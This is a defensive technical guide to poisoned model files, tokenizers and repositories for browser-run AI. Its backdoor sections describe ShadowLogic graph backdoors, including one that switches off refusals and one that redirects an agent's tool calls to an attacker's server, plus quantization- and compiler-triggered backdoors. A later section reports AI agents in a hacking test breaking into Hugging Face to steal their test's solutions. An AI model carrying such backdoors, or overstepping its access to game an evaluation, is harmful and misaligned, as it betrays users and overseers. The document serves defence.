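A round-trip test needs no reference copy. The developer decodes each ID to its string, encodes the string again and checks that the same ID comes back. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) used this test to find tokens that a tokenizer can never produce from text. The test can also reveal some tampering. Many tokenizers build words from smaller pieces by following a list of merges, and a string that an attacker has pasted in usually has no merges leading to it, so encoding it gives several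 shorter tokens instead of the original ID.

The test can miss tampering, though. Some tokenizers look for a whole piece of text in the vocabulary before trying any merges. Purason, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) point out in *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* that this makes the test meaningless, because any string in the vocabulary returns its own ID. In the six-token example, the altered entry "unlocked" encodes to 3 and decodes back to "unlocked", so it passes. Swapping "deny" and "allow" passes even in tokenizers without this shortcut, because merges can still build both words.

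Tokenizers that no one has tampered with can also fail this test. Purason and colleagues examined a common way of extending a vocabulary to a new language and found that, on average, about 4 to 10% of the added tokens were unreachable. Land and Bartolo attribute most unreachable tokens to configuration errors. A failed test is a reason to inspect the entry, but the cause may be an old mistake by the model's publisher.

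A known-answer test catches the swap. The developer encodes a few sentences with a trusted copy of the tokenizer and stores the resulting IDs in the page's code, where the page can compare them with the IDs its own copy produces. For BERT, the first ID after the start marker in "deny all unauthorized users" must be 9772, and a swapped file gives 3499. The page can repeat the test on each visit, even when the file comes from the browser's cache. The test covers only the tokens in the chosen sentences, so it suits a few words that matter to the site, such as those an abuse filter must recognise.

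If something goes wrong, a log of the text alone may not reveal the cause. NVIDIA recommends recording the token IDs too, so an investigator can see what the model received and predicted. The IDs can be turned back into the visitor's words, so a site that promises to keep text on the device has to keep this log there as well.

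## Backdoors in model weights, ONNX graphs and compiled models

Many warnings about downloaded models concern pickle, a Python format whose files can run code when loaded. An attacker can publish a pickle "model" that takes over the computer of anyone who opens it. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues report in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) that researchers who monitored Hugging Face for three months found 91 malicious models.

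Browser runtimes do not read pickle. An ONNX file can only combine operations from a predefined list, such as multiplying matrices or comparing numbers, and none of the standard operations opens a file or starts a program. Digregorio and colleagues therefore consider it unlikely that an ONNX model could run an attacker's code.

A format can avoid pickle and still be unsafe. The same team found six flaws that let a model file run code in Keras and Skops, two Python tools that store a model's structure as JSON. In one case, the file gave the name of Python's function for running commands in place of a model layer, and Keras called the function. NIST's *CVE-2026-1462 Detail* describes a more recent flaw that lets a model run code despite Keras's "safe mode". ONNX is safer because its list of operations is so limited.

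Pickle can still harm a developer who reconverts a model from its original weights, because those weights may be in a pickle file. PyTorch, the Python library used to create most of these models, has a `weights_only` setting that restricts loading to numbers and other simple data.

A model on a web page may also expose visitors to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition the attacker chose. The condition is usually a trigger in the input, such as a phrase, and the model can respond to it without any malicious code.

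### A backdoor in the weights

Suppose an abuse filter gives each message a score and blocks any message that scores above 0. Each word below counts as 1 if it appears in the message and 0 if it doesn't. The filter calculates an intermediate value `h` and then the score:

```text
h     = max(0, blue + harvest − 1)
score = 3 × insult − 10 × h
```

| Words in the message | h | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
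| insult | 0 | 3 | Blocked |
| insult, blue | 0 | 3 | Blocked |
| insult, harvest | 0 | 3 | Blocked |
| insult, blue, harvest | 1 | −7 | Allowed |

The attack changes only one weight, which is −10 here and would be 0 in a clean filter. Testing "blue" and "harvest" separately does not reveal the backdoor. Testing every pair of words in a 30,000-word vocabulary would take about 450 million tests, and an attacker can choose a longer phrase.

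Real attackers train the model on examples that contain the trigger and have the wrong label, rather than setting the weights by hand. Training spreads the effect over many weights, so nobody can find the backdoor by reading their values.

### ShadowLogic: a backdoor in the graph

An attacker can add operations to a model's computational graph to create a backdoor without any training. Wickens, Schulz and Bonner (2024) at HiddenLayer demonstrated this on three models in *ShadowLogic*.

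The simplest target was ResNet, an image classifier. The added operations checked for pure red pixels and, if there were any, raised the score for "tench", a kind of fish. The team put a red square on 11 test images, including ones of a parachute and a hammer, and the altered model labelled all of them "tench". Without the square, its output matched the original model's.

A second version of ResNet needed no special image, because the added operations changed the answer to "Pomeranian" whenever the original calculation produced "German shepherd". In YOLO, which finds several objects in a picture, a similar edit removed people from the results whenever a cup was also in view.

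The third model was Phi-3, a language model from Microsoft. Its trigger check used standard ONNX operations:

1. `Equal` compared every token in the user's message with every token in the trigger phrase.
2. `ReduceMax` produced a 1 for each trigger token that appeared anywhere in the message.
3. `ReduceMin` produced a 1 only if all of them had appeared.

If the result was 1, the graph replaced the model's output, token by token, with a sentence the team had stored in the file. Phi-3 receives the whole message only at the first step of its reply, so the added operations marked the trigger's appearance for later steps. They wrote the marker into the model's cache, which holds intermediate results for earlier tokens.

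A later paper, also titled *ShadowLogic* (Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring, 2025), describes a graph backdoor that switches off a model's refusals. Without the backdoor, Phi-3 and Llama 3.2 refused every harmful request in the test. With the backdoor and its trigger phrase, the attack succeeded on 62% of requests to Phi-3 and 70% to Llama 3.2. Replies took 1.2% longer, too little for most users to notice.

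### Agentic ShadowLogic

In *Agentic ShadowLogic*, Divyanshu (2026) added a backdoor to an ONNX version of Phi-4. The model's own output triggers the backdoor, which activates when the model is inside a tool call and about to generate `://`. It then raises the score of a chosen token to 10,000, which forces the model to output that token, and repeats this until it has inserted the address of the attacker's server. That server logs the request and forwards it to the real site.

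HiddenLayer's tokenizer attack on Phi-4 also redirected web addresses, but it changed `://` everywhere, including in the visible reply. The graph backdoor changes only the tool call, so the user still sees the correct address. In another demonstration, the attacker's server added a hidden instruction to the page it returned, and the model then gave the original address even when the user asked which one it had fetched.

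Divyanshu's backdoor consists of ordinary ONNX operations, so a browser runtime that can run the model should run the backdoor too. The demonstration itself did not run in a web page.

### Survival under fine-tuning

*Persistent Backdoors* (Ring and Divyanshu, 2025) compared the two kinds of backdoor on a small image classifier that detects people. Both used a red square as the trigger, which was meant to make the model report that nobody was there. The researchers then fine-tuned both models on clean data.

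| Model | Accuracy on ordinary images | Images with the trigger misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.77% | 36.16% |
| Graph backdoor | 76.77% | 100% |
| Graph backdoor after fine-tuning | 77.43% | 100% |
| Weight backdoor | 67.39% | 73.82% |
| Weight backdoor after fine-tuning | 77.32% | 35.68% |

Fine-tuning removed the weight backdoor completely. The fine-tuned model got about 36% of these images wrong, as did the original model. Fine-tuning had no effect on the graph backdoor because it changes a model's weights but not its operations.

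The comparison overstates the graph backdoor's advantage because the weight backdoor was crude. It lowered accuracy by nine percentage points, and better weight backdoors last longer. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained language models with backdoors that survived standard safety training.

The graph backdoor also survives only if the developer keeps the altered graph. Copying just the weights into a clean version of the model's code leaves the added operations behind. *Agentic ShadowLogic* says its backdoor persists through fine-tuning, but the evidence is this test on a small classifier. Schulz and colleagues acknowledge they did not test it on language models.

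### Conversion as a link in the chain

A model trained in PyTorch can't run in ONNX Runtime Web until somebody converts it to ONNX. The same person usually quantizes it, which means storing each weight with fewer bits to make the download smaller. That person often isn't the model's original author, as with the default sentiment classifier in Transformers.js. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) report that third parties also quantize many GGUF models, and that Hugging Face hosted more than 70,000 models in the most popular family of GGUF quantization formats.

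Anyone who converts a model can add a backdoor to its graph or weights, and an impostor repository could then distribute the altered model. Conversion does not remove an existing graph backdoor. Ring and Divyanshu's backdoor remained after the model was converted from PyTorch to ONNX and then to TensorRT, Nvidia's format for its graphics chips.

An honest converter can also do damage by activating a backdoor that the original author left dormant.

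### Backdoors that quantization activates

Quantization rounds each weight to one of a small number of values, so many different weights end up the same. If the values are 0.1 apart, any weight between 0.25 and 0.35 becomes 0.3, and an attacker can change it within that range without affecting the quantized model.

A scam filter might add up the weights of suspicious words and block messages that total more than 1.3. A scam message contains four such words. The attacker first trains a malicious filter that gives each word a weight of 0.30, so the message totals 1.2 and gets through. The attacker then raises each weight to 0.34, which brings the total to 1.36, and the filter blocks the message. Anyone who tests this version finds nothing wrong, but quantization rounds every weight back to 0.3 and the message gets through again.

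Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, applied this method to two translation models. They trained the models to swap words for "friend" and "enemy" when translating military messages from English into Ukrainian. Then they calculated the range in which each weight could move, and retrained the models on correct translations while keeping the weights within those ranges. The table shows the share of friend-or-enemy terms that the models reversed.

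| Model | 16-bit original | 8-bit version | 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200 | 0% | 55.96% | 82.27% |
| M2M100 | 0% | 83.32% | 85.02% |

The messages were synthetic and followed templates, which may have made the swap easier to learn. The attack also lowered the model's score on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, by 5 to 6 points, which a careful tester might notice.

The attacker has to guess how others will quantize the model. When Dardini and colleagues designed the attack for 8-bit quantization, it reversed 86% of terms in M2M100 at 8 bits but only about 5% in a common 4-bit format. The guess is easier for browser models because Transformers.js downloads 8-bit weights by default when it runs on the CPU. But the experiments used a different 8-bit method from ONNX Runtime's, so the attacker would have to adapt the attack to ONNX Runtime.

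More complicated quantization doesn't prevent the attack. The popular GGUF formats choose the rounding steps for a whole group of weights at once, so the attacker can't calculate exact ranges. Egashira and colleagues instead estimated the ranges from each weight's rounding error, and could target nine GGUF formats with one model. In tests on three language models, the gap between the quantized versions and the originals was 88.7 percentage points for writing insecure code and 85.0 for inserting content the attacker had chosen.

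The method also works on agents. *AGENTQ* (2026) describes a test in which a user asked for the return on a $1,000 deposit. In all ten runs, the 4-bit model made the correct tool call and a hidden one. The 16-bit model never made the hidden call. The user's message contained no trigger phrase, so quantization alone activated the attack.

The quantization tool may also be malicious. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) mentions an attack in which an altered tool controls whether each weight is rounded up or down. The original model is clean, so inspecting it does not reveal the attack.

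### Backdoors that appear after compilation

Before running a model, many systems compile it, merging and reordering its operations to make it faster. The new order can slightly change the results because computers round numbers at each step. In standard double-precision arithmetic, `(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3` gives 0.6000000000000001, while `0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)` gives 0.6.

These differences are normally harmless. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) used them to build a backdoor that appears only when an unmodified compiler compiles the model. They looked for a trigger that produced unusually large values early in the model, then set a threshold between the values that the original and compiled models produced. Only the compiled model crosses the threshold when the trigger is present, and the team trained the later layers to give the wrong label whenever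 this happens.

They tested six image classifiers with three compilers (PyTorch's own, Apache TVM and ONNX Runtime) on a CPU and a GPU. Before compilation, the trigger worked no better than chance. Afterwards, it produced the attacker's label in 96.6 to 100% of cases. On ordinary images, the compiled and uncompiled models agreed at least 99.9% of the time. Four backdoor detectors found nothing suspicious in the uncompiled models. The attack also worked on the language models BERT and RoBERTa, with 99% success.

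Fine-tuning weakened the backdoor but did not always remove it. In three classifiers, the attack's success rate fell from about 100% to 24%, 18% and 5%, compared with 10%, 10% and 1% for clean models.

Chen and colleagues also examined 100 popular models from Hugging Face with no known tampering. In 31 of them, they found patterns that made the compiled model give a different answer from the original. This result is less alarming because the team had searched for images on which the model was almost undecided between two labels, where a tiny difference can change the answer, and because the patterns covered large parts of the image.

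Both main ways of running models in a browser involve the kind of software the study tested. ONNX Runtime Web is an edition of ONNX Runtime, and the MLC project uses TVM to compile WebLLM's model libraries. But the study ran its tests on ordinary computers rather than in WebAssembly, and rounding can differ between setups. These differences could make the attack unreliable across visitors' devices, but could also hide it from the developer. One version of the backdoor worked 99.8% of the time with PyTorch's compiler on a graphics card and no better than chance in the five other setups.

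### Malformed model files

An attacker can also use a model file to exploit flaws in the program that reads it. In early 2024, Cisco's Talos researchers reported several such flaws in llama.cpp, the runtime for GGUF models. In one of them, CVE-2024-21836, llama.cpp read the number of tensors (blocks of weights) from the start of the file and multiplied it by the size of one record to decide how much memory to reserve. A very large number made the multiplication overflow, so the program reserved too little memory and wrote past the end of it. On an ordinary computer, this could let the attacker run code. llama.cpp's developers have since fixed the flaw.

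A WebAssembly build contains the same model-reading code and can have the same kinds of flaw, but the browser's sandbox limits the damage. A faulty write stays within the module's linear memory and can't overwrite the compiled instructions, which the browser keeps elsewhere. It can alter other data in that memory, such as the visitor's text or the model's scores, and may change which of the module's functions runs next. At worst, the attacker can do roughly what a poisoned WASM binary could.

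The sandbox does not prevent crashes, and it doesn't cover libraries that read model files in JavaScript. *TensorFlow.js weights-manifest shape DoS PoC* demonstrates a flaw in Google's library using a list of weights that declares 500 million text strings. The accompanying data file is empty, but the library runs out of memory preparing for the strings. On a web page, this would probably crash the tab.

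### Hashes and graph inspection

A hash check can expose a backdoor only if somebody added it after the developer recorded the hash. Schulz and colleagues write that traditional checksums are ineffective against graph backdoors. This is true of a checksum that covers only the weights. A hash of the whole ONNX file also covers the graph, so any added operation changes the hash. If the model keeps its weights in a separate file, the developer needs a separate hash for each file.

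The developer can look for a backdoor that was there from the start by inspecting the graph in a free viewer such as Netron. In a simple classifier, operations that compare the input with stored values are suspicious, and so is an `If` that chooses between two outputs. But an attacker can hide these signs. Schulz and colleagues describe disguising a condition as a matrix multiplication, the most common operation in a language model.

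Comparing the graph with one from a fresh conversion is more reliable because it reveals any additions, regardless of their appearance. Different versions of the conversion tool produce different graphs, so the developer should use the original version and settings if possible.

Commercial scanners can warn about suspicious graphs, JFrog's with *ONNX-BACKDOOR* and Palo Alto Networks' with *PAIT ONNX 200*. HiddenLayer says its scanner detects the ShadowLogic demonstrations, but this is an easy test because HiddenLayer built them.

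A clean scan can also be misleading. Digregorio and colleagues uploaded two working Skops exploits to Hugging Face, with permission, and the site labelled both "Safe" because none of its scanners supported the format. Even a perfect graph scanner would miss a backdoor in the weights, including one that activates only after quantization or compilation.

### Testing what the model does

Another approach is to look for a backdoor's effects rather than how the attacker built it. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that monitors how a running model interacts with the computer, for instance by opening files or network connections. The system detected every attack in the team's tests and raised no false alarms on 77,974 real models. But the team deliberately left out attacks on a model's predictions. The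 system would miss a backdoor that makes an abuse filter let a threat through, because that doesn't open any files.

The developer has to test the model's answers, using the same quantized file and runtime that visitors will use. Tests of the original model can't reveal a backdoor that conversion activates. Comparing the original and converted models can reveal it if the test includes the affected inputs. A general quality score may miss the problem, since a translation model can do well overall while reversing the meaning of a few crucial words. Dardini and colleagues suggest testing such words specifically.

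Conversion can also change some of a model's answers when nobody has tampered with it. Schulz and colleagues cite tests of the ONNX Optimizer, a tool that simplifies graphs, in which nearly 30% of image classifiers changed in accuracy. Random errors spread over many inputs probably come from rounding. If the errors all favour the same label or involve the same words, the developer should investigate.

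Some researchers are trying to repair suspect models without identifying the attack. *ReQOR* (2026) describes a method that compares the internal calculations of the original full-precision model and the quantized model on harmless inputs and corrects the differences. Developers who have only the quantized download can't use the method.

Backdoors with an input trigger are the hardest to find by testing, because the model behaves normally until someone enters the trigger phrase. Converting the original weights again won't remove a backdoor that their author put there. For an important decision, the developer could run a second model from an unrelated source and have a person review any disagreement. An attacker would then have to plant a backdoor with the same trigger in both models.

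## Hugging Face as the source of model files: the impostor repository and the intrusion of 2026

Pages built with Transformers.js normally download their model files from Hugging Face, so to get a poisoned model onto those pages, an attacker needs either a convincing repository there or control over one that developers already use.

### The false Privacy Filter

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds personal information in text so that a program can remove it, according to The Hacker News (2026). A site could run a model like this in the browser to strip names and addresses from a message before sending it to a server.

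By 7 May an imitation called `Open-OSS/privacy-filter` had reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the attacker had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, including a link to OpenAI's documentation. The main difference was an instruction to download the whole repository and run `start.bat` or `loader.py`.

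`loader.py` printed fake training messages and then called `_verify_checksum_integrity`, which fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it, without checking any hashes. On Windows, the command installed a program that stole saved passwords, login cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and keys for servers. On macOS and Linux, it failed without an error message.

The repository had about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer says both numbers were almost certainly inflated. Of the accounts that liked it, 657 had names in one of two auto-generated patterns, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. HiddenLayer does not estimate how many people ran the script.

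The company also found a nearly identical script in six repositories under another account, `anthfu`. Most were named like GGUF conversions of popular models. Developers often use conversions by people they don't know, so an unfamiliar account name would not have seemed odd.

A web page that loaded only model files from the false Privacy Filter would not have received the malware. Transformers.js requests `config.json`, the tokenizer files and the ONNX model, but never `loader.py` or `start.bat`, which a browser could not run anyway. HiddenLayer doesn't list the repository's model files or report any tampering with them. The page would have worked normally if the attacker had copied OpenAI's files, but the model would have failed to load if there was no ONNX file.

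The repository could still have harmed the page's visitors. If a developer had tried it out on a Windows computer, the attacker could have stolen the passwords for the site's server or for an npm account and then altered the site's code.

The page would also have kept requesting `main` from a criminal's repository. The criminal could have added a filter that missed card numbers, and the page would have loaded it for the next new visitor and sent any card numbers the filter missed to the server.

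Hashes don't help a developer who has chosen the wrong repository, because they match the impostor's files. Likes and download counts are poor guides too. Following the link to the model from the publisher's website is safer. An organisation can also restrict its developers to a list of approved repositories, much as Mozilla keeps an allow list for Firefox.

### Re-registered account names

Saraf and Balassiano (2025) found in *Model Namespace Reuse* that when a user or organisation deletes its Hugging Face account, anyone can register the account's name again. The new owner can then create a model with the same name as one of the old ones, and any program that requests the model by name gets the new owner's files.

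If the original owner deleted the account, programs that use the model stop working until somebody takes the name, which may alert a developer. If the owner first moved the model to another account, the programs keep working, because Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one.

Suppose a company buys a start-up, moves the start-up's models to its own account and deletes the start-up's account. Web pages that use the old name keep working because Hugging Face redirects their requests. If an attacker then registers the start-up's old account name and uploads a model under the old title, Hugging Face stops redirecting and delivers the attacker's model.

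Saraf and Balassiano, researchers at Palo Alto Networks, tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services that let customers run models from Hugging Face. Both still offered models whose owners had deleted their accounts. The researchers registered one of the abandoned names for each service and uploaded a model with hidden code. When they deployed these models, the code gave them access to the environment where each service ran the model. They then removed the code.

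Google had marked the Vertex AI models as verified, and the mark stayed with the name after the owner had gone. Since the researchers reported the problem in February 2025, Google has scanned daily for models without an owner and blocked their deployment. The pair also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models under names anyone could register. The researchers demonstrated the method but don't report any criminal use of it.

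The hidden code from these tests would not run in a browser. An attacker targeting web pages would upload a poisoned ONNX model or tokenizer file instead. `fetch()` follows redirects automatically, so the site's owner might never learn that the model had moved.

Saraf and Balassiano recommend searching a project for model names, including in default settings and comments. On a site that uses Transformers.js, the search should include the library, because it loads a default model when the developer names only a task. If Hugging Face redirects one of these names to another account, the developer should check the new owner and put the new name in the code.

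### What the agents could reach in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face's production systems, apparently to steal the solutions to their test.

An intrusion at Hugging Face threatens two layers of a site that runs models in the browser, because the company both serves the model files and publishes Transformers.js, the JavaScript that controls all the other downloads. An intruder who could write to the model storage could alter any model without knowing its owner's password, and one who could publish packages could alter Transformers.js.

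Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorized access to some internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that users host on its site). It described its published packages and container images (ready-to-run copies of its software) as "verified clean".

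Hugging Face published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. According to the summary, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected to the test. The agents also read records of searches on the dataset server.

Dubach (2026) points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the number five understates how far the agents got. They also reached an internal database, groups of production servers and a few source-code repositories. Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 operations on its stores of credentials and server keys, but the agents still read one object that held 136 keys.

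They also obtained write permissions. Dubach does not say whether these covered any public models, and he does not name the source-code repositories. An intruder who wanted to poison models, rather than find test solutions, might have done much more harm with the same access.

### How Hugging Face checked for changes

Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed what the agents had done by recovering about 17,600 actions from the agents' logs and matching them with records from the company's systems. They also reviewed the internal database's audit log, a record of operations on the data, for the whole period. They found no writes from the affected servers, according to Delinea's *Every credential was a read*. Dubach reports that the company also found no unauthorised commit, change to an automated build, container image or package that had shipped.

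The evidence that the packages were not tampered with is somewhat stronger than the evidence for the models. The company wrote on 16 July that it had verified the packages, although it did not explain how. For public models, it reported only that it had found no sign of tampering. That conclusion depends on complete logs, and the investigators could decipher most, but not all, of the agents' encrypted commands. Still, the agents had no known reason to alter a sentiment classifier, and nothing in the published findings suggests that they did.

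Anyone who recorded a model's hashes before the intrusion can check whether its files have changed by downloading them again and comparing the hashes. The owner of a page that loads files from `main` and has no recorded hashes has to rely on Hugging Face's investigation.

The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, and the company announced the intrusion on 16 July. If the agents had altered a model on the first day, web pages could have delivered it to visitors for up to five days before the sites' owners knew to check. A page that checked the model against hashes in its own code would have rejected the altered file from the first request.

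Hugging Face advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent account activity. People who publish models should also check their commit history, because a thief with a stolen write-access token can add a new version to `main`.

### Fixing the revision to a commit

Saraf and Balassiano recommend fixing each model to a specific commit. In Transformers.js, this takes one extra setting. The 40-character commit ID appears here as dots:

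```js
const classifier = await pipeline(
  'sentiment-analysis',
  'Xenova/distilbert-base-uncased-finetuned-sst-2-english',
  { revision: '…' }
);
```

The page no longer follows `main`, so new commits don't affect it. The developer has to change the ID to get an update, and can compare the new files with the old ones then.

A fixed commit also protects against re-registered names. An attacker's new repository normally doesn't contain the old commit, so the request fails. The attacker could make the old commit ID work again by copying the original repository with its whole history, but the ID would then lead to the original files.

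This works because Hugging Face stores models in Git, a system for tracking versions of files, and Git calculates a commit ID from the files themselves:

1. Git computes a hash of each file. For large weights, it uses a small text file that contains the weights' SHA-256 hash.
2. It lists the file names with their hashes, and computes a hash of the list.
3. It writes a record with the list's hash, the previous commit's ID, the author, the date and a message. The hash of this record is the commit ID.

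Changing one character in `tokenizer.json` changes the file's hash, which changes the list's hash and then the commit ID. Git normally uses SHA-1, an older hash method. In 2017 researchers constructed two different files with the same SHA-1 hash, but they had to design both files together. Nobody has publicly shown how to make a new file that matches the SHA-1 hash of an existing one.

The browser does none of these calculations. It puts the commit ID in the address and accepts whatever the server returns, so an intruder who controls the server can still send a poisoned file.

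A developer can do the full check on their own computer. When they download the repository with Git, Git computes the IDs from the data it receives, so an altered file won't match the old commit. Git's extension for large files checks the weights against their SHA-256 hash. The developer can then compute a SHA-256 hash of each file and store it in the page's code for the browser's `integrity` check.

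The table compares a page that follows `main`, one that uses a fixed commit, and one that also has the files' hashes in its code. It covers only visitors with no earlier copy of the files in their browser's cache.

| What happens | `main` | Fixed commit | Fixed commit and hashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner, or a thief with the owner's token, adds a poisoned version | Poisoned file loads | Original file loads | Original file loads |
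| An attacker re-registers the account name and uploads a poisoned model | Poisoned file loads | Request fails, or original file loads | Request fails, or original file loads |
| An intruder at the hub swaps the file | Poisoned file loads | Poisoned file may load | Browser rejects the file |
| The file was already poisoned when the developer chose it | Poisoned file loads | Poisoned file loads | Poisoned file loads |

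If a page is pinned to one commit and the owner later corrects a flaw in the model, the page keeps using the old version until the developer switches to a newer commit. If the owner deletes the repository, the page stops working for new visitors, unless the site hosts its own copy of the model.

### Model signing

A digital signature can show who made a file, which a hash can't. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released a tool for signing models. Engineers from Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer led its development. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) explain in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* that the tool handles models of any format and size. OpenSSF later released a common format for the signatures, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) introduce in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*.

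The publisher signs a list of the files' hashes, as Holmes recommends. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, this list, called a manifest, also gives the path of every file in the model. One signature can therefore cover the weights, the graph, the tokenizer file and the chat template.

Publishers can sign with a key they keep themselves or with Sigstore, an open-source service that npm also uses for package provenance. With Sigstore, the publisher logs in through an identity provider such as Google or GitHub. Sigstore issues a certificate that links this identity to a temporary key, and the tool signs the manifest with it. A public, append-only log records the signature. The certificate expires within minutes, so the publisher has no permanent key for a thief to steal.

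To check a model, the developer gives the tool the files, the signature, the identity they expect and the identity provider, as Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows. The tool then has to confirm four things:

1. The hashes of the downloaded files match the manifest.
2. The signature on the manifest is valid for the key in the certificate.
3. The certificate contains the expected identity, from the expected provider.
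4. The public log contains the signature, made while the certificate was valid.

The third check would have exposed the false Privacy Filter. Its owner could have signed the files and passed every other check, but couldn't have obtained a certificate in OpenAI's name without access to an OpenAI account. The developer has to know in advance which identity to expect, and if a volunteer converted the model to ONNX, it is the volunteer's identity.

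Signatures also offer good protection when an intruder controls the hub, because the intruder can alter the model but can't sign it as its publisher. The intruder can delete the signature, so the check works only if the developer treats a missing signature as a failure. They can also restore an old version that has known flaws and a genuine signature. That version would pass the signature check, but a fixed commit or a recorded hash would reveal the change.

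### How widely publishers sign models

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's model site Kaggle has also adopted the specification. Transformers.js does not download models from either site by default.

Signing still appears to be uncommon elsewhere. As of May 2026, the latest release of Sigstore's signing tool was *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), which came out in October 2025 and is labeled "Alpha", an early stage of development. In March 2026, the Coalition for Secure AI (2026), another industry group, published a guide to signing with a section on NVIDIA's experience. A developer who requires a signature for every model would probably have to give up most models that run in a browser, or check and sign copies of them.

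### Checking signatures in the browser

The official signing tool is a Python package, so a web page can't simply include it. But code in a browser can check Sigstore signatures, and the company Tinfoil has used such code since 2025. Tinfoil runs AI models on servers with special hardware meant to keep even the company from reading users' messages. Its web chat checks that the software on those servers matches the published source code.

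Tinfoil first compiled its checking program from Go to WebAssembly. The result was about 80 MB, roughly 17 times the size of ONNX Runtime's binary, and the page sometimes took more than 15 seconds to load. *Building a Browser-Native Verification Stack for Tinfoil* (Servan-Schreiber and Berra, 2025) attributes the size to Go's support code and to cryptographic libraries not designed for the web. Tinfoil used this version for over six months.

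The replacement uses the browser's built-in cryptography and is under 50 kB, including 37 kB for the part that checks Sigstore signatures. Download size is therefore no longer a good reason to leave signatures unchecked.

A page would need additional code to check a signed model. Tinfoil's program checks software on a server, whereas the page would have to read the model's manifest and hash each downloaded file. Hashing several gigabytes of weights would run into the same memory limits as any other check on them.

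Servan-Schreiber and Berra warn that a web server normally supplies the checking code along with the page, so an intruder on that server can remove the check. This is a serious problem for Tinfoil, whose users want protection from Tinfoil itself. It matters less for a site that takes its models from Hugging Face, because the checking code comes from the site's own server, and an intruder at Hugging Face could alter the model but not the check.

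The Freedom of the Press Foundation is developing WEBCAT, a browser extension, to protect visitors from the site's own server as well. WEBCAT compares a page's code with a signed manifest before the code runs. It protects only visitors who have installed it, on sites that take part.

Checking signatures in the browser makes most sense for a page that must accept new versions of a model without a new release of the site. Such a page could follow `main` and load any version that the expected publisher had signed. On most sites, the developer can check the signature once, when choosing a commit, and put the files' hashes in the page, so the visitor's browser needs no signature software.

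## Lockfiles: what they pin, and the PackageGate flaws

Developers have to record any hashes for their model files by hand, but npm records package hashes automatically in the lockfile `package-lock.json` and checks later downloads against them. The package hashes also cover the inference runtime, as long as the site uses the copy that npm installed.

### A lockfile entry for ONNX Runtime Web

Socket's *onnxruntime-web* lists about 3.5 million weekly downloads for the package. The entry below comes from the lockfile of `lfm25-vl-webgpu`, a browser demo hosted on Hugging Face. This copy shortens the address and the hash and omits four of the six dependencies.

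```json
"node_modules/onnxruntime-web": {
  "version": "1.23.2",
  "resolved": "…/onnxruntime-web-1.23.2.tgz",
  "integrity": "sha512-T09JUtMn…",
  "license": "MIT",
  "dependencies": {
    "onnxruntime-common": "1.23.2",
    "protobufjs": "^7.2.4"
  }
}
```

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| First line | The folder where npm unpacks the package |
| `version` | The exact version. The project itself asked only for the range `^1.23.2` |
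| `resolved` | The address of the package archive, here on npm's registry |
| `integrity` | The archive's SHA-512 hash, in the format that browsers use for Subresource Integrity |
| `license` | The licence that the package states |
| `dependencies` | The packages that the runtime needs, mostly given as ranges |

Each dependency has its own entry in the lockfile, with an exact version. For example, ONNX Runtime Web accepts any `protobufjs` version from 7.2.4 up to the next major version, and the lockfile fixes it at 7.5.4. An entry can also contain `hasInstallScript`, which marks a package with a script for npm to run during installation. ONNX Runtime Web has no such script.

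The same lockfile lists a second copy of the runtime. Transformers.js 3.8.1 requires the development build `1.22.0-dev.20250409-89f8206ba4`, so npm put that build in a folder inside Transformers.js and gave it a separate entry and hash. A developer who searches for `onnxruntime-web` and stops at the wrong match could check a runtime that the library doesn't use.

### The hash covers the WASM binary

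According to npm's *package-lock.json*, the `integrity` hash is computed from the file that npm unpacked in the package's folder. That file is the `.tgz` archive, which holds the whole package, compressed. For ONNX Runtime Web, the archive includes the WASM binaries and their loader scripts, which ONNX Runtime's *Add wasm and mjs files to package.json exports to improve bundler support* lists by name.

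If an attacker alters one byte of `ort-wasm-simd-threaded.wasm` and repacks the archive under the same version number, the archive's SHA-512 hash will no longer match the one in the lockfile. npm then reports an error and stops the installation, without analyzing the WebAssembly code. A lockfile can catch a swapped binary that `npm audit` would miss, provided that npm recorded the good version's hash first.

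This hash covers the archive, but the browser downloads only the binary, so the developer needs a separate hash of the binary for the page's `fetch()` call.

npm also checks the archive only when it unpacks it. Malware on the developer's computer could replace the binary in the project folder afterwards, and the lockfile would stay the same. npm keeps a hidden second lockfile in that folder to save time, and it decides whether this copy is current partly from the folders' modification times. Its documentation warns that someone can edit a file deeper inside a package without changing the time on the package's folder.

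### npm install and npm ci

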